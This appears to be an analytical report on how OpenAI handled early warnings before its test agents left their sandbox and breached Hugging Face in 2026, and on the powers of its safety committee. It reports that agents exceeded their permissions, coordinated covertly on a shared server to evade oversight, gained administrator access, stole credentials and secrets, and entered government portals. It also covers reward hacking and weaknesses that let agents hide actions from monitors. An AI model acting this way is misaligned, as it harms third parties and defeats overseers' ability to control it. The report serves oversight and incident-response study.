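Staff at X knew for months about problems with Grok's images but struggled to find anyone at xAI to tell. Something similar happened within a single company, OpenAI, in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. The agents left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem in late May, about 46 days before the breach.

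No customer was using these agents. Stopping them would have delayed some tests and perhaps a release, but OpenAI would not have had to withdraw a product or refund anyone. The argument that only senior people can accept the consequences of stopping is therefore weaker here than it was for ChatGPT or Grok.

Some warnings inside OpenAI seem never to have reached anyone with the authority to act on them, while others seem to have reached someone with that authority who let things continue. Faster escalation would help only with the first kind of failure.

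### Where the account comes from

Most of what is known comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. The company had hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a second account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and analysed more than a thousand records of what the agents had done.

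METR could confirm little about who at OpenAI knew what. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the May observations, and excluded its own investigation process and planned remedies. Nearly all the records METR examined dated from 7 July or later. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR wrote that it had noted every removal important to its conclusions. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

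This account of the warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company had some reason to play down what its staff knew, so its admissions are probably more reliable than its explanations. OpenAI describes teams and roles but names nobody.

### The observation in late May

In May, agents in training that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. Some also got access to the internet when their tasks did not allow it. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or report that it stopped anything.

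Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, summarise the admission as OpenAI having known of the internet access since late May. But a company can hardly act on what only one of its teams knows, and OpenAI says that six weeks later the message board and its significance were still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". If that is accurate, the failure was in passing the warning up, because it either never reached the people who ran incident response or reached them in a form that they didn't recognise as important.

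OpenAI's partial explanation is that agents' behaviour can fall outside its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour may require people from several specialist teams. A training team that saw agents trading notes might have treated it as cheating, because models often find ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI describes it as a constant problem. A security team that saw the same notes might have worried more about the server. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not said what the team thought or whether it told anyone.

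It is also uncertain how much a stop in May would have prevented. Some agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, but this happened in an unrelated research project, and OpenAI has found no evidence that it was connected to the July breach. A less direct connection is that OpenAI trained the unreleased research model that carried out most of the breach while the message board and the internet access were available. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, notes that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded models for using methods it had not intended, which can make them more likely to do so again. Stopping the training in May might have produced a model less inclined to do this, though no one has tested that.

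OpenAI might have counted the warning time from earlier dates. Its records show an agent writing a file to the server on 20 April, 82 days before the breach, but no one noticed at the time. The May observation is the earliest that anyone at the company is known to have made.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using the server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped, and the breach began 14 days later.

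The warning had reached people whose job was to respond to it, and they knew about the message board, so this was mainly a failure to act. The staff closest to the warning knew more of the detail than any executive and still made the wrong call, which is evidence against assuming that engineers will stop a system whenever they have the information and are free to act.

OpenAI has not explained why the responders judged the test safe to continue. They may have taken signs of hacking as normal, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack. They may also have been satisfied once they found a harmless-sounding source for the alert. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, but OpenAI does not report that the responders discovered this. The agents kept that control until early July.

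It is also unclear who decided to let the evaluation continue. Sabin writes that on-call staff "determined" that it could go on, but OpenAI says they "advised" it. If they had the authority to stop the test, they chose not to use it. If they could only make recommendations, someone else either accepted their advice or was never asked. OpenAI could easily clarify this, and the answer matters for deciding who should be able to order a stop.

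Escalation also failed after the 27 June alert. Eight days later, the leaders of incident response still did not understand that the agents were communicating, although their own on-call responders had found the message board. Informing these leaders should have been easier than informing anyone in May, because the incident response team already had the information.

### The pause of 5 to 7 July

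The agents sent the server so much traffic that it stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, during the repair. They found an unauthorised user account and other evidence of a break-in at administrator level. That day, OpenAI took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage as evidence and cancelled the agents' credentials. It had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning. According to METR, it also paused some evaluations while it investigated.

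OpenAI responded quickly by closing the security hole that the agents had used, limiting the requests they could send and reporting the flaw to the company that makes the server software. The measures it lists all concern the server, not the agents' habit of contacting one another and looking for a way out. The leaders did not know how far that habit had developed, which may explain the omission. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July but did not publish who approved it or what conditions had to be met.

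Researchers then started tests with at least tens of thousands of agents. The first runs in METR's records began around 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours later, agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt server. They soon set up a new message board.

The restart makes it harder to say what would have happened if the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June. The July pause lasted about two days. A pause of the same length in June would have ended on 29 June, 12 days before the breach, and the agents would presumably have resumed what they were doing unless someone had identified the behaviour as the problem. A pause gives people time to investigate, but that helps only if those who decide on the restart have all the information. On 7 July, the team that had seen the agents in May and the responders who had traced the alert in June held the most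 important piece of that information.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | Who knew | What followed | Time to the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet | An unnamed internal team | No reported stop | About 46 days |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, traced to a hacking test and a message board | On-call responders | Advice that the test could continue | 14 days |
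| 5 July | A failed server and evidence of a break-in | Responders and their leaders, who did not grasp the role of the message board | A pause, repairs and a restart on 7 July | 6 days |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | On-call responders | Tests halted from 17:37 UTC | 8 days after it began |
| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Responders, then Hugging Face and OpenAI's leaders | Wider shutdown and public disclosure on 21 July | 9 days after it began |

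### From the breach to the link with OpenAI

OpenAI's agents were in parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a security incident, not knowing that the agents had caused it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.

The investigation that made the connection started with a different alert. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts inside its research systems. Responders again traced it to ExploitGym, and at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert, they began stopping the active runs. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's own systems. According to the timeline, the theft happened at 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so stopping the runs within two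 hours would probably have prevented it.

On 20 July, a week after the breach ended and four days after the public announcement, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. Before the breach, OpenAI had seen agents using the server as a message board and a route through the network, but the people handling the July enquiry seem not to have connected that with the news about Hugging Face until the credentials matched.

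Even after that, stopping the agents completely took several days. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with this family of research models by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model most involved in the breach. On 29 July, ten days after the first tests were halted, staff found another version of a model from the same family still running and shut it down. OpenAI did not have a complete list of what was running, which limited its ability to carry out a shutdown.

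### Telling people outside the company

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the day after. It took much longer to report access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access occurred in June, and OpenAI discovered it in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. It acknowledged the episode at a hearing in October.

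Going by the months alone, between 32 and 91 days passed before the discovery, and between 10 and 40 more before the government heard about it. The first delay was a failure of detection, but during the second the company already knew. It may have spent some of that time working out what had happened, but officials responsible for a health system would need an early warning even if the details were uncertain, because they can restrict the portal themselves.

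Outsiders have also discovered incidents that OpenAI missed. A September Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, says that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to test the site for weaknesses as early as 13 May, 59 days before the breach. He and others who reviewed the evidence saw no sign that this attempt had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report describes part of it, one agent's use of another person's account to look for a file, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond this.

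Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that catching the activity in May could have prevented the July breach. That may be true, but news of it would have had to reach someone who understood it, and the internal team's observation less than two weeks later did not. In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found the activity.

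### Emails to the top executives

Besides the people who had noticed something specific, other employees had complained to OpenAI's top leaders before the breach that the company was not watching closely enough.

On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed senior executives months before the breach to warn that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests (full text also available from DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). Executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Workers had also asked about weaknesses in the software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and two employees said that managers brushed these questions aside or acted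 on them too slowly.

Reporters saw the emails, so the evidence that the employees sent them is stronger than the evidence for the employees' complaints about how managers handled other questions. The newspaper does not name the executives who replied or give the date. Its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article states. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said that the company took every security concern seriously, had internal channels for reporting safety issues and had slowed some AI development while it strengthened its protections. He also recognised "a need to move faster". In the remarks the newspaper quotes, he does not dispute the executives' reply.

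This was a failure to act at the top of the company. The employees had written directly to people with the power to delay the tests, who appear to have understood the request and refused it because of the release schedule. This fits the objection about executives' commercial targets.

The warning was about general weaknesses, not an incident, which makes it less damning than it might seem. An executive who received it could not have stopped a breach that had not begun, but he could have paid for better monitoring or delayed the tests until it was ready. OpenAI later concluded that it had needed the monitoring. In its August report, it admitted that its existing checks on models' reasoning had concentrated on agents that write code for staff, with less attention to research tests. The emails had apparently identified the gap through which the breach happened. But large companies receive many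 warnings about inadequate security, and the article does not indicate how many of them OpenAI's executives heard and rightly set aside.

Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. Very senior executives therefore already had authority over security. Moving it up to Altman would have made no obvious difference, unless he cared less about the schedule than his colleagues did.

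In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into its systems, and Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. His report sat in the official system until he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company directly. They responded, the report reached the right engineers, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

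Wardle's case is the clearest example in this episode of a senior person speeding things up. It also shows that the ordinary route was not working, and most people who find a flaw do not have the chief information security officer's contact details.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Whether employees will pass on the next warning depends partly on what they think will happen to them if they do. In early October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

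The two sides disagree about why the three were fired. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's first report, in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI's spokesperson said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy. In a note of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders wrote that they had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They insisted that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. OpenAI has not made the details public.

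In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He wrote that it told him this verbally and gave no examples, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

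Wang's case is different. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, states that an executive had given Wang access to his or her email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The letter also denies that any of the three leaked information for a press article about OpenAI's models, and states that board members and senior executives knew about Balesni's contacts with other companies.

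Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without harming the people involved or revealing confidential material, and an employee can be both a sincere critic and careless with secrets. The company had also tolerated open dissent. Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad to be allowed to say it, and 394 employees had signed a petition for slower AI development. But if Korbak's description is accurate, OpenAI dismissed him for how he did his assigned work, without telling him what he had done wrong. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the researchers' complaint as an accusation that the company puts corporate interests ahead of safety.

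None of these accounts connects the three dismissed employees with the two who emailed executives before the breach. The dismissals came after the incident, so they cannot explain the silence in May or June, but they matter for later warnings. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak because nobody could tell which conduct was now forbidden. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, an employee who has heard only that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outside experts may decide to say less. The letter asks OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside organisations, which would be useful whichever side is right.

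### The incident response that OpenAI promised

OpenAI conceded in its August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It promised a single process for incidents in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, which it will add to its existing plan for responding to AI safety incidents. As part of this process, OpenAI will define which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised contact between agents and attempts to get round security limits, and how severe each one is. It will set a route for automatic alerts and employees' observations to reach the right people, and specify which teams must take part. It will also clarify who decides on pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, notifying others and approving a restart.

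Each part corresponds to something that went wrong. With defined behaviours, the team that saw the message board in May would not have had to decide for itself whether it was important. A set route would have sent the observation to the people running incident response. The last part, deciding who may stop and restart, covers both the advice of 27 June and the approval of 7 July. The need to clarify this suggests that staff had been unsure who had that authority.

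OpenAI also described a faster alert system. It has extended automatic monitors that examine a model's actions and its written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. These monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those who receive the page can end the experiment themselves. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

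The 30-minute rule comes close to a pre-authorised stop. When staff are unsure about an alert, the activity now stops unless they can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test kept running after staff had traced the alert to it. The rule would have made a stop more likely but not certain, because responders might still have called the alert harmless, even though it was real, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. The rule needs to make clear whether "false positive" means that nothing happened or that what happened was acceptable. The severity definitions could settle this, since they list unauthorised communication between agents.

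With 30 minutes for the notification and 30 for the check, OpenAI would have decided to pause by 13:03 UTC on 19 July, an hour after the alert. That is an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets, and more than four and a half hours before staff began stopping the tests. This assumes that OpenAI would apply the same limits to an alert from its ordinary security tool, though it describes them only for the monitors that read the models' reasoning. It also leaves out the time needed to halt the runs after the order to pause.

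OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The company made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for, and METR's scope did not include checking it. Even if the estimate is right, that is much less notice than the 14 days responders had after the June alert or the 46 days after the May observation. OpenAI had signals before the breach, and better detection would help only if staff acted on what the monitors found.

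The monitors also depend on models continuing to reason in a form people can read, which Korbak and colleagues warn is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's research leaders agreed in their 9 October note that keeping models monitorable needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, the monitors, which are the fastest part of the new system, will lose much of their value, and the company will again depend on people noticing and reporting odd behaviour.

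Only some of this existed on 26 August. OpenAI said the wider monitoring and the paging were working, though it was still extending them. It was still developing the severity definitions, a tool to halt whole categories of tests across the company, and a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. It only promised to clarify decision rights.

The new arrangements were tested within a month. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet, and that a review of earlier records had found other cases of unauthorised access that nobody had detected. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models, so someone with authority had used it more readily than in June. But the undetected cases mean that the monitoring still had gaps in September, and staff could not escalate incidents they did not know about.

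OpenAI said in a note of 9 October that it was finalising contracts with the outside safety assessors it has promised to place inside the company. If these assessors have a right to approach the board, they could take a warning there when a manager is reluctant to pass it on. Neither that note nor the August report specifies which post can order a stop when on-call staff disagree, or which post must approve a restart.

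## OpenAI's safety committee and the decisions to pause or withhold models

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has written authority to stop a release. It is a small group of non-executive directors who oversee how the company develops and releases its models, and they are about as senior as anyone who could order a stop. In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice, released a model it had rated a critical hacking risk, and held back that model's successor. The committee could have ordered some of these steps, but the public evidence mostly shows management taking them.

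### How the committee became independent

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024 with four directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Its job was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor, who also chairs the board, was the committee's chair. The other two directors were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Five senior employees also sat on the committee, including the heads of security and of preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. At this stage the committee had no authority to stop anything, and people whose work it reviewed helped write its advice.

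In September 2024, Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the members on safety tests before each major release. The committee, along with the full board, could delay the release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. Members would also receive reports on models already in use and approve the company's safety framework.

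A year later OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because they supervise charities and OpenAI's parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is a nonprofit. Both officials agreed not to object, on conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones. The safety committee stays at the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and see what its directors see. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

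The rule about stockholders directly addresses one objection to senior authority, that the people who can stop a system also have revenue targets. It binds directors, but its wording does not cover the executives who run tests, plan launches and report to those directors.

### What the committee can stop

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI describes the committee's power most exactly. The committee can require measures to mitigate a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even for a model that has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

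Neither agreement mentions withdrawing a model that customers already use. The committee could argue that it has this power because it oversees "deployment", which continues for as long as people use a model, and because a mitigation measure could in principle apply to a model at any stage. But the furthest measure the agreements name is halting a release, and taking a product away from millions of users goes further than delaying it. An approval right is also poorly suited to withdrawal, because it applies to things the company proposes to do, and the company can leave a model running without proposing anything.

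The committee seems to have the power to halt a release, but no clear power to order a rollback or a shutdown afterwards. It is also unclear whether the committee can pause training, because it oversees model development but the agreements don't list a training pause among the things it can order. The contract that defines the approval right might settle both points, but OpenAI has not published it. The nonprofit's board can also remove the company's directors, but that isn't a practical way to deal with a fault overnight.

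In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), critics of the restructuring called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan and singled out the power to halt a model's release. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told Route Fifty that he expected the committee to have a "pretty active role" (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

Kolter gave a milder description in an Associated Press interview a few days after the agreements (Matt O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He said they largely confirmed the committee's existing authority, and that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

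### Four decisions in 2026

| Decision | Who announced or explained it | Reported role of the committee | State of things afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause of reinforcement learning, August | OpenAI, in a post by no named author | Overseeing the investigation of the Hugging Face breach | Largest training run restarted on 28 August |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI; Altman discussed the government's review | Entitled to a briefing, with power to delay | Released to a limited group first |
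| Pause of training for the most capable models, September | OpenAI | None reported | Resumed on 1 October, with no live internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | None reported | OpenAI still gave it as an example of a held-back model on 18 November |

The committee works in confidence, so it may have advised on any of these decisions even where no role was reported. But the agreements made it the public's main assurance about safety at OpenAI, and the public cannot see what role it played in most of that year's important decisions.

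In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed the work case by case to decide what could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these decisions to the breach and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring.

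OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Only senior people can accept losses of this kind, so a senior person presumably approved the pause, but OpenAI did not say who. Its statement of 18 August does not mention the committee, and makes staff responsible for pausing an activity when they cannot clear a serious alert in time.

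Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the largest planned runs remained on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI said that before going ahead it wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what its makers intend. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. The largest run restarted ten days later, according to a Not For Private Gain (2026) report by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring. The same report contains the only documented role for the committee in these weeks, citing OpenAI's July statement that the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the breach.

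On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating. Critical is the top level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model at this level can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). AFP reported that the release began on 3 September with selected customers.

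The procedure for clearing Astra is easier to establish than who cleared it. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the 2024 rules, company leaders brief the committee before a major release. If OpenAI followed both, the committee knew about the rating and chose not to stop the release, though it may have delayed it or asked for changes.

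Independent directors had reason to examine two features of the decision closely. First, the framework called for an update before any model became Critical, because it described no safeguards for that level. Not For Private Gain points out that when OpenAI gave Astra that rating, it had not updated the framework since April 2025, and argues that the company was improvising its protections. OpenAI had promised an update in its August statement, which concedes part of the point. Second, OpenAI was relying on monitors of the model's reasoning to warn it of the next breach, but according to InfoQ, its own safety report on Astra recorded a substantial decline in how well people can monitor that reasoning.

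Altman confirmed that the US government had first reviewed Astra under a voluntary scheme, saying "we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The scheme can give officials access for up to 30 days. The White House has not published the scheme's terms, so outsiders don't know what officials could have required.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report by Beaumont, connects the pause to a wider set of disclosures, including that agents had entered government websites without permission. It quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

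OpenAI itself would decide when it was confident enough to resume training. It did so on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and made this public about three weeks later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before resuming, the company rebuilt the training environment to work offline and had teams of its own agents try to break out of it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it restarted training.

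This is a much better basis for a restart than OpenAI had in July, when it repaired a server that agents had crashed and resumed its tests three days after the crash. This time OpenAI tested the behaviour that had caused the trouble. But it concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether an agent could reach the internet undetected with more effort.

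The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, adds that METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

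On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI had proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". A safety case, as used in the nuclear and aviation industries, is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration. A document of this kind would have given the committee something definite to approve or reject before training restarted, but no account of the restart mentions the committee doing so.

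**GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI announced on Monday 28 September, while the training pause was still in force, that it would not release Astra's successor. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Jain said OpenAI had trained the model to keep going when a task became difficult, and it was less lazy than earlier models, but a persistent agent is also more likely to do something nobody authorised.

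Beaumont writes that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. If so, their warning reached someone with authority, who stopped the release before any customer had the model. That compares well with April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, despite its testers' doubts. But OpenAI has not said who made the final decision, and Jain may have made it or only explained it. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would go on testing the model internally. The decision protected customers, but it did not necessarily protect anyone from an agent running in the laboratory.

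The agreements give the committee the power to hold back a release, but in this case management appears to have acted first. The committee's power may have influenced the decision without being used, since executives who expect directors to object may prefer to withdraw a model before the review. Or management, under pressure after a summer of incidents, may have held the model back regardless. Nothing published so far favours either explanation.

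OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is the company's latest general account of who makes these decisions. It describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it reaches customers. It also commits OpenAI to training its frontier models without live internet access. It says OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. That wording is weak for a committee that is supposed to have an approval right, and it leaves management to decide which matters the committee sees.

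### The dispute over the preparedness team

The committee relies on others to tell it about risks, so it matters who inside OpenAI has a full picture of them. For some years the preparedness team had that picture. It assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them, and its head sat on the original committee in 2024.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. According to a summary of the report in The Next Web (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI had described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public.

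OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, and added that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

OpenAI and the newspaper disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both describe much the same arrangement, with specialists dividing the subjects among them, but they disagree about whether specialists under one manager still count as a team. For the committee, the practical issue is whether anyone below Jain compares risks across subjects. The July breach involved hacking, model training and coordination between agents, and OpenAI failed to connect what different groups had seen. If only Jain compares risks across subjects,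 the committee's view of the whole depends heavily on one person's briefings.

Staff turnover adds to the difficulty. The previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the breach, according to Not For Private Gain. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in the autumn. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he argued in a 3 October essay that the sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's view matters here because he prepared the kind of evidence that directors rely on.

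### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on AI alignment, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on testing models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He kept his government post as a senior adviser, and the Foundation said that in that role he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

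Christiano (2026) explained his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, where he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He offered these figures as rough statements of belief, not results from a model. He thinks AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress very suddenly. He also worries that training agents to maximize reward may teach them to escape human control, and thinks the recent incidents make this more than a theoretical possibility. He does not believe that the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

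He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices. He also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify, a standard that is hard to apply to the committee he joined.

Christiano's appointment strengthens the committee in two ways. Like Kolter, he can assess management's technical claims himself. He also has no vote on the company's board, while D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on both boards. If nobody has left the committee, two of its five members now answer only to the nonprofit. His arrival seems to meet Delaware's condition that a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. But California's condition specifies a "current" director, which might mean someone who was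 already a director in October 2025.

### Could the committee act within hours?

Not For Private Gain makes the fullest case against the committee. The committee's members are all part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit has hired people to give grants. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026, Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have had the committee in mind. The group also doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes before the July breach, or whether the committee had any part in the decision to restart tests on 7 July.

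Kolter's testimony at the same trial is the best evidence against the suspicion that the committee only signs what management puts in front of it. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information before a final review had held up a release. He reported no pushback from the company. But he gave no dates, models or reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delays lasted or whether they prevented anything.

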